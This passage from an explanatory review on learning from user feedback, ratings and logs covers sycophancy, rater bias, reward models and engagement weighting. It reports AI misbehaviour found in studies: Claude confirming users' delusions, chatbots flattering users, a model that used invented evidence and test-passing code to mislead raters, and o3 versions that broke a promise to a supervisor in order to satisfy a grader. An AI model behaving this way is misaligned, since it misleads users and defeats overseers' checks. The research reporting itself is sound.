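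Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict each kind of rating from a person's responses to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 articles and then got a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, one based on their predicted ideal preferences, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual-preference and ideal-preference recommendations differed. For instance, recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to include personal finance tips, and those based on actual preferences were more likely to include a paternity scandal.

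Apart from the first row, these figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

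All participants read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the ratings aren't limited to people who wanted to read it. A developer who trained on clicks or enjoyment would pick the first column, while one who asked whether people felt better off would pick the second.

The experiment compares different standards of judgment more than judgments made at different times. People answered soon after reading, and nobody reported a week later whether they were glad to have read about the scandal. The question about feeling better off is also close in meaning to the question about ideal preferences, so recommendations based on ideal preferences were likely to do well on it. The result on using the service again is more surprising, because companies often assume they must maximize clicks to keep users. But it is a small difference in what people said they would do, and Khambatta and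 colleagues didn't observe whether anyone came back.

The most useful finding for developers may be that the same behavior could predict both actual and ideal preferences. The models for both used the same information about which articles a person was inclined to read now or save for later, and differed only in the ratings they had learned to predict. A developer could therefore collect considered answers from a small group and use them to interpret everyone else's behavior, as long as the same behavior reflects the same preferences in both groups.

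*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looks at how people explain such gaps. Americans aged 18 to 24 spent a minute scrolling through eight Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but hadn't engaged with such posts more often while scrolling. One participant had once liked a conspiracy post and then received a flood of similar ones they didn't want.

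The final sample had only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues had excluded four who showed no gap, so we can't estimate from the study how common gaps are. The test for a gap was also lenient, since participants passed if they engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin is close to treating it like the rest.

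In interviews, the same 20 people arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented person. These feeds used more trustworthy sources than a feed ranked by engagement and were about as politically mixed. That seems more hopeful than Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, which dropped the other side's tweets. But people may recommend balanced news to someone else without wanting it themselves.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

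Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has interaction logs of a kind that outside researchers rarely see. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched them for conversations that might lead people away from their values. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit them. They define values as lasting principles that guide a person across situations and that each person has to discover for herself.

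Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It could pressure him into putting economic needs first when he cares more about the forest, which would distort his value judgment. Or it could write a public comment for him that misstates his position, which would distort his action even though he understood the facts and knew what he valued.

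A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for distortion. A conversation has this potential if the assistant confirms false or questionable beliefs, or if the user leaves moral judgments or value-laden decisions to the assistant. They rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The quarrel conversation, in which the woman asks once whether she was wrong and then edits her draft, would probably count as mild. In the severe cases, people returned dozens of times for the exact words to send to a partner, or repeatedly asked Claude to rule on who was right.

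Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient check on a four-level scale.

Severe potential was rare, even for beliefs, where it was most common at about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For value judgments and actions, the rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. But moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. A developer who checks a log only as a whole could easily miss a problem concentrated in conversations about people's private lives.

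They also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or saying that they regretted a message. Finally, they compared thumbs ratings in a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. The last two columns below show whether the share of thumbs-up among all ratings was above or below the average for the whole collection:

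| What may be distorted | Signs that it happened, December 2025 | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.018% of conversations | Above average | Well below average |

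The feedback collection contained some cases of distorted value judgments, but the December sample had none. The feedback collection covers a longer period, and people who choose to rate a conversation may have more trouble than most users.

Ratings were low where users voiced regret. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted to a partner, an ex or a relative, and then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These cases come closest to showing a conflict between what users do and what they endorse, because the same person used the draft and then disowned it. But in many of them the message had gone badly, so some people may have regretted the result more than the words. A rating also applies to the whole conversation, and a user could have given it after things went wrong, so we can't tell from the low ratings whether these people had approved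 of the drafts at first.

We also can't tell from these conversations how often people regret what they send. In the December sample, 0.018% is about 270 conversations, but a conversation counted only if the user returned to it and complained. Many people who regretted a message would have had no reason to tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and their ratings stayed above average. Claude had told some of them that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. They hadn't rejected the replies, so their own judgments don't conflict. But endorsement requires a person to be informed, and these users weren't. They would probably still approve if asked again a week later, so a developer can't rely on delay alone to correct for false beliefs.

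The above-average ratings for potential distortion are weaker evidence. Someone who asks for a verdict on her partner and gets one has what she asked for, and the verdict may be right. We don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that questioned them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it. They also note that some people may want to defer to the AI, which isn't necessarily a problem if they do so knowingly.

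Developers seldom train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which they call a preference model. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that invited replies with disempowerment potential, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. From sets of increasing size, the researchers selected the reply scored highest by the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. As the sets grew, the share of selected replies that took over the user's judgment would rise if the model favored such replies and fall if it disfavored them.

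Neither happened much, so the reward model had little preference for or against such replies. It didn't favor them as strongly as the thumbs ratings might suggest, but training with it probably wouldn't make them rarer either. The conversations were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes labeled two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best." The real effect could be smaller than the measured one.

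### When people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

The Claude study observed people but didn't control which replies they got. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

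On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where a large online community had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgment of themselves were larger, and telling them that the reply came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change those effects.

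Most of this evidence shows that people preferred something that also did harm. For example, people liked sycophantic replies that made them less willing to repair relationships. Cheng and colleagues' main results don't include a later question about whether participants still approved of the advice, so we can't conclude that they would have rejected it. Some may have been right not to apologize. In the experiment with real conflicts, both the chatbot and the researchers had only one side's account.

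Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. This misunderstanding is the best sign that their approval conflicts with what they would endorse. Under Bernheim's test for mistakes, a developer needs two pieces of evidence before discounting that approval. The misunderstanding is one, and the other would be an experiment in which people preferred a different reply after learning how the chatbot had reached its verdict.

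Someone who has tried the alternatives is at least better informed than someone who has seen a single reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

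This result makes it harder to attribute the preference for agreement to ignorance of other options. People may knowingly want to feel understood, and a developer has no obvious reason to treat that wish as an error. But 45.4% preferred one of the other two, and participants chose minutes after talking, before the advice could help or hurt them. Their choice is therefore evidence of what they want during a conversation. Asking them again a week later would show what kind of conversation they wish they had had.

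Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the preference they found may be a dislike of criticism. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that people don't need full agreement. Participants' average trust score was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot and 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinions, both significantly higher than the 4.56 for one that opposed them. Trust in a discussion partner differs from satisfaction with advice about a quarrel, but a developer may be able to drop sycophancy without losing people's approval.

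### Problems with asking people

All of this research relies on what people say, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked university graduates about such things as poor grades and compared their answers with the university's records. The graduates reported embarrassing facts more accurately on a website than to a telephone interviewer, but some still gave false answers.

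Questions about ideals encourage socially desirable answers, because most people know they are supposed to prefer careful reporting to scandal. Letting people answer privately should help. Asking about a particular event instead of a general aim might also help, because it is easier to claim to value honest criticism than to say one is glad to have received it last Tuesday. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having people design feeds for an invented person, but this may only have replaced what people claim to want for themselves with what they think others ought to see.

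People also overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) combined 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher.

Khambatta and colleagues asked how much people would pay each month for their recommendation service, and the average answer was 2.19 for ideal recommendations and 1.84 for actual ones. If both groups exaggerated by the same proportion, people really would pay 19% more for ideal recommendations. If they instead exaggerated more about things they feel they ought to value, by a factor of 1.35 for the ideal service and 1.1 for the other, the real figures would be about 1.62 and 1.67, and people would pay slightly more for actual recommendations.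 A developer can avoid this problem by giving the answer a real consequence, for instance by letting people choose the kind of reply they will get for the next month.

Hindsight also affects later answers. If the woman's partner reacted badly to her message, she may say that she never wanted it, even if it was the best message she could have sent with what she knew. If he forgave her at once, she may approve of a reckless message. In both cases, her answer reflects how things turned out. Such answers are useful, but a developer who trained on them without asking about outcomes would penalize the assistant for some partners' unreasonable reactions.

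These defects affect absolute levels more than comparisons. If everyone overstates their wish for criticism by the same amount, a developer can still compare two critical replies. Comparisons are least reliable when one option sounds more virtuous than the other, as in most studies of the gap between behavior and endorsement. Behavior isn't subject to hypothetical bias, which is a good reason to keep using it to check what people say.

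### Huckleberry Finn's conduct and his judgment

Even a sincere and considered answer can be a worse guide to someone's values than what they do. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues this in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as his society taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out in a canoe to report Jim. But when he meets two men looking for runaways, he tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterward he thinks he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

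Huck would not endorse his own choice if asked. Arpaly thinks he deserves moral credit for it anyway. In her view, a person deserves credit for responding to the features that make an action right, whether or not he believes they make it right. During their journey, Jim has shared his hopes and fears with Huck, who has come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim because he sees him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also why betraying him would be wrong. Someone who let Jim go only because he was squeamish or couldn't be bothered to row ashore would deserve no credit.

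Arpaly makes a similar argument about people's own interests. Her example is Emily, a graduate student in chemistry who has always judged that she should get a doctorate. Emily becomes restless and unhappy for reasons that count against staying, though she hasn't recognized them as reasons. If she leaves, she will think she is giving in to a whim. Arpaly holds that leaving may still be more rational than following her judgment and staying.

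These cases are the reverse of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose considered judgment seems to reflect his values better than his craving does. Neither considered judgment nor behavior can always take priority, because the first would mislead us about Huck and the second about the addict. Suppose the woman in the quarrel conversation says in a survey that she should have been firmer with her partner, but on several evenings she has deleted the accusations from her drafts before copying them. An assistant trained only on the survey will write harsher messages, even though her edits may better reflect how she wants to treat him.

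Arpaly's argument is convincing in Huck's case partly because readers already know that slavery is wrong and the novel shows them what moves him. A developer has neither advantage, and can't tell whether the woman cut the accusations out of care for her partner or fear of him. If she was afraid, her survey answer may represent her better. Arpaly's argument gives a reason to take conduct seriously when it conflicts with a person's stated judgment, but only if we know what the person was responding to.

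A pattern across situations can partly show why a user softens her messages. If she softens those to her partner and friends but leaves equally harsh sentences in a complaint to her landlord, she probably isn't just avoiding conflict. If she softens everything, timidity becomes a more likely explanation. The developer could also show her the pattern and ask whether it reflects something she cares about. She might say that she had never thought of herself as considerate but would like the assistant to keep writing that way.

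## What hired raters' judgments are evidence of

When a user's behavior and her later judgment disagree, a developer may want an opinion from someone with nothing at stake. Hired raters supply such opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on these opinions, then trains the assistant to earn high scores from it. The meaning of those scores depends on who the raters were, what they had to decide and how much they could see.

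### From instructions to a reward model

Suppose a developer pays ten people to read the woman's prompt from the quarrel conversation and say which of two replies is better, one that agrees with her or one that questions her account. Companies disclose little about how they run this step (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, *Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023), so research studies give a clearer picture of the working conditions.

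*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest accounts of how hired raters work. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long stories. Each rater saw the question, the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. The stories were far too long to read in the three minutes allowed. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs under similar rules, but had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Although whether a program works has a right answer, the students' judgments correlated at only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

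A developer also has to decide how to handle disagreement among raters. Suppose seven of the ten raters in the quarrel comparison choose the questioning reply. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the result looks the same as a vote of ten to none. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the 70% preference into a gap of about 0.85 between the two replies' scores. But the gap is the same whether all ten raters found the choice close or were firmly divided, seven to three, in favor of assistants challenging people.

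### Three questions about the same two replies

Depending on their instructions, raters might choose the reply they like, the one that follows the developer's rules, or the one that would help the particular user. If they choose the reply they like, their choices are evidence of their own preferences as readers of someone else's conversation.

If raters are given a rule such as "don't take sides after hearing one account", a rater who likes a reply that sides with the user should still mark it down. His rating then mostly reflects the values of whoever wrote the rule and his interpretation of it.

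Raters who are asked what would help the woman have to predict what would help a stranger. A developer can test such predictions by asking users a week later whether they got the help they wanted. If the raters predict poorly, their answers are weak evidence of what users endorse, even if they worked carefully.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how much the question can matter. They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half they picked the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested how often each model scored an unsafe reply to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which reply to an ordinary prompt was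 more helpful:

| Comparisons used for training | Preferred the unsafe reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so the harmlessness comparisons didn't teach the model about helpfulness. The model trained on both halves couldn't distinguish answers to one question from answers to the other, so it learned a compromise, which nobody had asked for, between helpfulness and harmlessness.

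### Judging facts and judging violations

A developer can ask raters whether a reply breaks a rule, or ask them about the facts the rule depends on and work out the violations from their answers. The two methods should give the same result, and Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether they do.

The researchers made up four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 2,000 images or comments for each rule. For every item, 20 people said only which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person saw any of the three. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

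People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of all meals and for 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute. A significant difference remained when the researchers told some people the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes.

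Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. Their rules were fictional and all their raters came from one website, so the effect could be larger or smaller for raters who apply a company's real policy.

The difference carried over into models trained on the two kinds of labels. Models trained on the factual answers wrongly reported more violations than models trained on direct judgments. Using the factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or throwing away at least half of the data.

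Suppose a developer asks raters whether each reply "takes the user's side" and automatically penalizes every yes. The assistant will probably become more reluctant to support people than it would if the same raters had judged whether each reply broke the rule. A developer may prefer a strict reading of some rules, such as those about dangerous instructions. But the developer should choose that strictness deliberately, and here it would be a side effect of the question's wording.

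### Pooling raters who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is and which question they were answering. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of options equally often and there is enough data, the reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

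In an invented example, 100 raters compare three replies to the woman's prompt. The first agrees with her, the second questions her account, and the third only recommends a counselor. Sixty raters rank the questioning reply first, the agreeing reply second and the referral last. The other 40 dislike seeing users challenged, and they rank the agreeing reply first, the referral second and the questioning reply last. Each row shows how often a reply wins:

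| Reply | Against agreeing | Against questioning | Against referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Questioning | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Referral | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The agreeing reply has the highest average, although most raters prefer the questioning one. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons gives scores of about 1.55 for the agreeing reply, 1.24 for the questioning reply and 0 for the referral. The reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer the agreeing reply to the questioning one, but only 40% do.

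Although this result could be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks the agreeing reply last, it depends on raters also seeing the referral. If they saw only the other two replies, the questioning one would beat the agreeing one by 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change what the assistant learns by changing which replies raters see, even if no rater changes their mind.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 raters in the example pretended to like the agreeing reply least, its average would fall to 40% and the questioning reply would win.

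Following the majority can also go wrong, because a comparison doesn't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most applicants but much worse for those who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to people from comparisons alone.

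Their partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were answering different questions. When the researchers judged replies by the low end of the range, one such model ranked the unsafe reply higher for 13% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the low end makes sense when one side of the disagreement is worried about harm. But in the quarrel example it would favor the agreeing reply even more, because the questioning reply is the one people disagree about.

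### Moral judgments that change between sessions

Raters also give inconsistent answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their past crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the tradeoffs were harder.

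The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Some people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore this change if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but follow it if they had worked out what they believed. The choices would look the same in either case. Other people's weights changed considerably from one session to the next. When a neural network was trained on people's earlier choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable.

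Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the influence implied by their choices was largest among participants whose answers were most stable, though we might expect them to describe their own reasoning best. They relied on a few features but reported that more had mattered.

This result is tentative. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. The reasons inferred from people's choices are also estimates, and a simple model can miss a consideration that someone uses only to break ties. Still, a rater who always gives the same answer isn't necessarily applying the standard she reports. Training on her choices may drop considerations she sincerely thinks are important, and training on her explanations may teach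 the assistant a standard she doesn't use. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone why someone's judgment changed, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this finding and offer two explanations. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still reward a reply because it seems supportive. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and reward the reply for matching their own belief.

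Shapira and colleagues then examined how such a bias affects training. For each of a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they collected 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Replies that endorsed the mistake had a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, the selected replies endorsed more mistakes on those questions and fewer on the rest. Optimizing for raters' approval can therefore reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores the correction higher. Across all the questions, though, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the same model before that training.

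In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a small model on the story questions, using a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two replies to their own prompts. Raters' approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment with programs, the model's code became harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

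The training in this study was less ordinary than it seemed, though other researchers cited it as a case of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model never saw the stories, and that the model in training saw them cut so short that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

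The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human raters. In the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team argues that many developers shorten texts in training and that real raters don't have time to check long documents.

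The point about real raters is fair, but the raters in the study could search the story, while the reward model had no access to it. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore poor evidence that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence about raters. They had three minutes and a financial incentive to be accurate, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers once the arguments for them became more persuasive.

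### Learning what the grader rewards

An assistant in training responds to a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and only indirectly to the people whose judgments went into it. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell from the assistant's behavior whether it is following the grader or those users and developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

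The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on those in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

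Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the trend was weak on some tasks. The versions differed much less when users and leadership disagreed, which suggests that the training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

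The grader in these documents was a program that scores code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But a reward model built from raters' comparisons is also an automated grader, so an assistant could learn to satisfy it in the same way. Rising scores from the reward model wouldn't reveal this, so a developer would have to check whether the assistant follows the reward model in cases where the reward model is known to be wrong.

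### How raters differ from users

The woman in the quarrel conversation has to live with the result of her message, so she has more reason than any rater to care whether the advice is good, but also more reason to want to hear that she was right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts than when independent raters judge the replies, because people who wrote a prompt are likely to share its mistakes. If they are right, votes from a site like Chatbot Arena, where voters write the prompts, have some of the same bias as a thumbs-up.

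Users and raters also know different things. The woman knows what her partner is like and whether the draft sounds like her. A rater with the right training may notice an error in a program or a medical claim that most users would miss, if he has time to look. Users often react within seconds, but they can also report weeks later how things turned out, which a rater who sees only the transcript can't do.

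Neither group represents everyone the assistant will affect. Wen's raters for the story questions all had to be native English speakers, and users who leave feedback may differ from those who don't. Kirk's *Putting the H Back in RLHF* presents PRISM, a collection of ratings from diverse groups that includes detailed information about each rater. With this data, a developer can at least check whether some group mostly chose the other reply when 70% of all raters preferred one.

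For the quarrel conversation, a developer could sensibly pay raters to check whether the draft was as short as the woman asked and whether the assistant treated her account of her partner as established fact, because the transcript shows both. Raters could only guess whether she was glad to have had that help, so that question is one for her to answer.

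## Combining logs, ratings and stated standards

Logs, survey answers and raters' judgments sometimes conflict, as the continuation rates and the later answers do in the invented quarrel log. A developer still has to train one assistant, and how they combine the evidence can determine which reply it learns to give.

### Filters and checks

The simplest method is to remove the records that break some standard and learn from the rest. In the quarrel log, a developer could drop every conversation in which the assistant treated the user's account of her partner as established fact. Filtering works best when bad records are easy to recognize, as with the complaints about correct refusals that Peng and colleagues relabeled. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on users' reactions to Meta's AI chatbot, and it sometimes penalized proper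 refusals. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only marginally, so they kept the data and added a separate reward for safety.

A filter also doesn't change what the remaining records mean. Suppose the developer removes the one-sided replies, and people continue the conversation more often after the warmer of two balanced replies. Training on continuation will then favor warmth, whether or not people endorse it.

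Another method is to train on one source and check the result against another. The developer could train on conduct but release a new version only if at least 55% of a random sample of users say a week later that they got the help they wanted. The questioning reply, at 66%, would pass this check, and the agreeing reply, at 48%, would fail it however much engagement it produced. But the result depends on the threshold. At 45% both replies would pass and the conduct data would favor the agreeing one, while at 70% both would fail.

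### Weighted sums

Many recommender systems give each behavior a weight and add up the results. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually pick the weights using judgment, user surveys and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later showed that the heavy weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content.

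In the quarrel log, conduct favors the agreeing reply by 0.61 and the later answers favor the questioning reply by 0.74, both on the logarithmic scale used earlier. If conduct gets a share w of the weight and the answers get the rest, the agreeing reply's lead is:

lead = w × 0.61 − (1 − w) × 0.74

The agreeing reply wins when w, the weight on conduct, is more than 0.74 ÷ 1.35, or about 55%. It wins at 60%, for example, but narrowly loses to the questioning reply when the weights are equal. The data don't show whether w should be above or below 55%.

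Sampling error makes the threshold itself uncertain. The later answers differ by 18 percentage points, but only 200 people in each group gave them. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The true difference could therefore plausibly be between about 8 and 28 points. If it were 8, the agreeing reply would win once conduct had more than about 36% of the weight. If it were 28, conduct would need more than about 65%. A larger survey would narrow this range, but the developer would still have to choose w.

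Even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning here, because each figure is a difference in value multiplied by its own β (how reliably people choose). If β for conduct is half of β for the answers, the 0.61 represents a difference in value of 1.22 on the answers' scale. The agreeing reply then scores higher once conduct has more than 38% of the weight.

Milli and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the best weight for each behavior is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Value-faithfulness is how much more often people perform the behavior on an item they would value more on reflection, and variance measures the noise in predictions of the behavior. Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, while likes have 0.3 and 0.09. The ratios are 10 and 3.3, so clicks get 75% of the weight even though likes are the better sign of value.

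The formula is a good reason for developers to consider noise, but it doesn't measure how faithfully a behavior reflects people's values. If we weighted the evidence in the quarrel log by sampling error alone, conduct would get about 96% of the weight, because 10,000 people produced it and 400 answered the survey. The result would be a precise estimate of how often people keep typing, which may not reflect what they value.

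To test the formula on links shared on Facebook, Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued links they gave a "love" reaction, and rated other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". Weights that took noise into account produced more value by this definition than weights that ignored it. They also reduced misinformation among the top links, even though the definition didn't include misinformation.

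### Training a chatbot on "love" reactions

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot trains on the same kind of reaction. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on a reply, but do so for only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average scores closely tracked changes in the real rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

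They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert raters' judgments, and they differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

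People often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. The 28% increase in hearts was also small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

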